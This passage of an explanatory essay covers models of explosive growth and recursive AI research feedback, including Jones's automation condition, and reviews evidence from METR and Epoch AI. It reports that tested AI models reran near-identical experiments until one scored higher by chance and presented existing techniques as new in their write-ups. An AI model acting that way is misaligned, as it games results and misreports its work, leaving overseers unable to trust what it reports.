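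The date of 2047 is harder to believe than the general point. By the formula above, an explosion 28 years after 2019 with e = 0.55 requires current growth of 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. The world economy was growing at about half that rate, so Roodman's fitted curve was already growing faster than the economy when he published it. Starting from 3% growth with the same exponent moves the date to about 2080.

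The probability of 10^−69 assumes that the equation is correct. Output is the equation's only variable, so it cannot represent a change in how people respond to wealth, such as the fall in birth rates as the world grew richer. Von Foerster's curve failed for that reason, even though it had fit earlier data very well.

The ancient figures are also close to guesswork. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Roodman's drafts, has argued that they are too unreliable to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Hanson fitted similar data in 2000 with a sum of exponentials, in which the economy passes through long eras of steady growth. Growth accelerates at each transition between eras, but output stays finite at every date.

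Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He takes the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth undermines natural resources.

### Jones's condition for explosion

Machines that do research could restore the missing half of Kremer's loop. Ideas raise output, people spend part of the output on machines, and the machines find more ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the condition under which this loop leads to a finite-time singularity. The equations are

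output = T^σ × K^α × L^(1 − α)

yearly increase in K = a fixed share of output − wear

yearly increase in T = K^β × S^λ × T^φ

where K is capital, and the number of workers L and the human research effort S are both constant. The condition is

σ × β > (1 − α) × (1 − φ).

Three of these letters have had other meanings in earlier sections. Here they stand for the following:

- σ is the percentage by which output rises when the idea stock rises by 1%. (It is not the elasticity of substitution.)
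- α is the share of tasks in ordinary production that machines do.
- β is the share of tasks in research that machines do.
- φ, as before, measures how far past ideas help to find new ones, and must be below 1.

To see where the condition comes from, follow a 1% increase in ideas around the loop. It raises output by σ%, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. When these rounds have finished, capital is higher by σ / (1 − α) percent. In the same way, 1% more capital eventually raises the idea stock by β / (1 − φ) percent. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original increase by

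γ = σ / (1 − α) × β / (1 − φ).

Each round of feedback is smaller than the last if γ is below 1, so the effect dies out, and larger if γ is above 1. The proof shows that in the second case some power of T then obeys an equation like the one for x above, with a positive e. Wear cannot stop the explosion, because it grows only in proportion to capital while the feedback grows faster.

(The proof has an odd history. Jones and two co-authors published the condition in 2019 with an error in the argument, which Philip Trammell found and repaired. In December 2025 Jones put the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro as a test, and it produced the shorter proof that he has now published.)

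Taking σ = 1 and the same degree of automation in production and research, γ has these values:

| Tasks machines do (α = β) | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 38 | 19 | 6.1 |

The economy crosses the threshold at 33% automation if φ is 0.5, at 50% if φ is 0, and at 76% if φ is −2.1. Capital already receives about a third of income, so at the highest of these values, 0.5, the economy would be close to explosive growth once machines did a third of research.

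Automating research alone may not be enough. If machines do all research but only a third of ordinary production, γ is 1.5 / (1 − φ), which exceeds 1 only if φ is above −0.5. With Bloom's value of −2.1 for φ, γ is 0.48. A large increase in new ideas then raises output, but the extra output is not enough to fund the machines needed to keep the growth rate of ideas rising.

The condition is also based on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between machines and people, which makes them fairly easy to substitute. With the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, the same degree of automation would have a smaller effect.

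Crossing the threshold does not determine when the singularity arrives. When α equals β, capital does not depreciate, and capital and ideas are accelerating together, the exponent e is σ × β − (1 − α) × (1 − φ). With φ = −2.1, e is 0.18 at 80% automation and 0.80 at 95%. If ideas grow at 1% a year, the singularity is 556 years away in the first case and 126 in the second. If automation has already raised the growth of ideas to 10% a year, these times fall to 56 and 13 years. How fast ideas grow after automation therefore matters at least as much as whether γ exceeds 1.

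### Population growth and patience in the research loop

Neither n nor p appears in Jones's condition. He holds population constant and remarks that steady population growth would not change the logic. It does change what happens below the threshold. Let workers and human researchers both grow at n, and let λ = 1 − β, so that people do whatever research machines do not. The long-run growth of output per person is then

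g = σ × n / [(1 − α) × (1 − φ) − σ × β].

With σ = 1 and φ = −2.1, this gives:

| Tasks machines do (α = β) | n = 0 | n = 0.85% | n = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 0% | 3.7% | 13% |
| 75% | 0% | 34% | 120% |
| 80% | explodes | explodes | explodes |

As automation approaches the threshold, each percentage point of population growth adds more to growth per person. The economy would need many centuries to get near the rates in the 75% row, because growth rises very slowly so close to the threshold. Beyond the threshold, the loop produces explosive growth even with no births. In this model, population growth above 3% is therefore not an obstacle at any level of automation, and population growth is necessary for economic growth only below the threshold.

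The discount rate does not appear in Jones's model because he assumes that people save a fixed share of output, whatever they expect. Real households might save less if they expected to be far richer in a few years, as Hanson's savings rule implies.

This could delay the explosion but would not normally prevent it. Jones's proof applies to any saving share that stays above some positive minimum, because such an economy accumulates capital at least as fast as one that always saves the minimum. The proof therefore holds unless households let their saving share fall toward zero.

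Near the singularity they would not. Investors earn r = i × α × output / K, where i is the share of the return they keep. The saving share is the growth rate of capital multiplied by K / output, which equals i × α × (growth of capital) / r. The savings rule says that r = p + a × g, and as g becomes very large, p no longer matters. The saving share approaches

(i × α / a) × (growth of capital / growth of output).

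At 90% automation with φ = −2.1, capital grows 87% as fast as output. If investors keep half the return, savers with logarithmic utility (a = 1) end up saving 39% of output and those with a = 2 end up saving 20%. Both shares are positive, so the explosion still occurs. As in Hanson's fast growth mode, the limit on saving depends on i and a but not on patience.

Patience does matter at the start. Less patient savers hold less capital, which pushes the date back.

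Very low values of *a* are a problem here too. If investors kept the whole return and *a* were 0.53, the formula would give a saving rate of 148% of output, so investors would have no best plan.

However, the finite-value condition matters much less in a model with a singularity, because it concerns a sum over an endless future. If the singularity comes after 30 years, the sum up to that date includes only 30 years of people. For families with logarithmic utility, well-being rises without limit as the date approaches, but so slowly that the total up to the date is finite. The equations do not describe what happens afterwards, so they cannot give a value to a plan for all time.

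### Two feedback loops in AI research

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek apply these ideas to AI in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, an April 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They distinguish a technological feedback loop from an economic one.

In the technological loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Ord explains how they get this from Jones's 1995 equation. They suppose that AI can do research as well as a person, and let T be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. The research workforce is then computing power C multiplied by T. Putting C × T in place of L gives

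yearly increase in T = δ × C^λ × T^(λ + φ).

With computing power fixed, growth explodes if λ + φ is above 1, because the effective number of software researchers can increase without new chips.

In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and people spend part of the extra output on computing power and research. A simplified version shows how the two loops combine. Suppose that each 1% improvement in T eventually leads people to buy m% more computing power. The growth rate of T then rises with T to the power

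e = λ × (1 + m) − (1 − φ).

If λ = 0.8 and φ = 0, then without the economic loop e is −0.2 and progress slows down. With the economic loop at m = 0.5, e is +0.2 and progress explodes. Two loops that are each too weak to cause an explosion can therefore cause one together. The full model extends this to a network of research fields, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive.

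A calibration needs values for λ and φ in each field and for the share of research that machines do. In the simulation by Davidson and his co-authors, the economy reaches a singularity within six years. Under the blow-up formula, a single loop reaches a singularity in six years only if e × g0 is about 17% a year. The technology must then already be improving by 83% a year if e = 0.2, or by 33% if e = 0.5. AI software may be improving that fast, but technology in the economy as a whole improves by about 1% a year. A singularity within six years is plausible only if rapid progress in AI spreads quickly to other technologies.

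The parameters are uncertain enough to reverse the result. With λ = 1 and Bloom's φ of −2.1, e is negative unless m exceeds 2.1, so the answer depends on whether AI research gets harder more slowly than American research in general has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists remaining research needs, including an estimate of the threshold with economic feedback, as well as surveys and field experiments inside AI laboratories.

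Ord has two further objections to models in this family, but also argues in their favour that efficiency is only one thing AI could improve. Researchers could also make AI more intelligent, so a model of efficiency alone is more like a lower limit.

His first objection is that raising T to a power is a convenient assumption that excludes a class of paths. If the growth rate of T is instead proportional to the logarithm of T, it doubles only when T is squared. Growth then accelerates forever but does not reach infinity in finite time, as in the case where the growth rate doubles every 20 years. Such a path is hard to distinguish from a hyperbola in a short record.

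The second concerns generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. Researchers must design, train and test each new system before it can improve the next one. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes at least three months and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and so on, squaring the factor each time, efficiency can rise by a factor of about 10^77 in two years, which is physically absurd but still finite. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a strict singularity but not, by itself, explosive growth. Ord expects acceleration to end once people can no longer shorten the loop.

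### Is AI speeding up research?

All these results depend on how much research machines can do, which Jones denotes β, and on how fast β is rising. Nobody has measured β directly. Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5, but it calls this a first attempt.

The best evidence of a loop comes from one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying its internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. They were confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.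 They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year.

On a hyperbolic path, if the pace has doubled in about a year because of feedback alone, the time left before the singularity is also about a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly writes that naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

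But one doubling is not enough to establish that the path is hyperbolic. If the growth rate doubles every year, the next doubling takes another year and no singularity follows. If AI assistance has given research a single boost, the pace stays at twice its old level. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the same feedback law as a random process, partly because the deterministic version cannot be used to work out when an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

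The doubling is also uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but notes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with no change in the underlying rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicate in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

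Evidence of faster discovery outside the AI companies is mixed. An August note from METR, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), compares recent progress with historical records. Solutions to problems on the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős appear to have clearly accelerated, although a reliable baseline is hard to construct. The note finds no clear acceleration across seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including chess programs, data compression and matrix multiplication. These efforts are closer than the Erdős problems to T in the models, because they track software efficiency over many years.

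Tests of AI working alone are less encouraging for the loop than METR's study of people working with AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a training technique. The models were judged against a recent method, developed by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They had not seen the paper describing that method and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours on specialised processors and had to produce ideas, run experiments and decide when to stop.

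GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for this and excluded gains from outside the task. Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both presented existing techniques as new in their write-ups, so a person would have had to check everything they reported.

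GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human paper, achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several bad results. Knowing the method therefore did not fully solve the problem, and the models were limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors judged the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the judges rejected both results.

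These samples are small. Epoch AI tested one discovery, and the other experiment used two. The companies have since released stronger models, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The findings also don't contradict METR's, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a team's pace while the team still chooses the questions and checks the answers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its incremental research, and that AI does not yet design its successor without human help.

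If the last few percent of research tasks done by humans are hard to replace, they could limit research much as weak links limit production. Otherwise, Jones's condition can be met with β below 100%. But on Bloom's estimate of φ, the condition also requires machines to do about three quarters of ordinary production, and that shift has barely begun. Capital's share of income, which equals α in Jones's model, is still nearer to a third.
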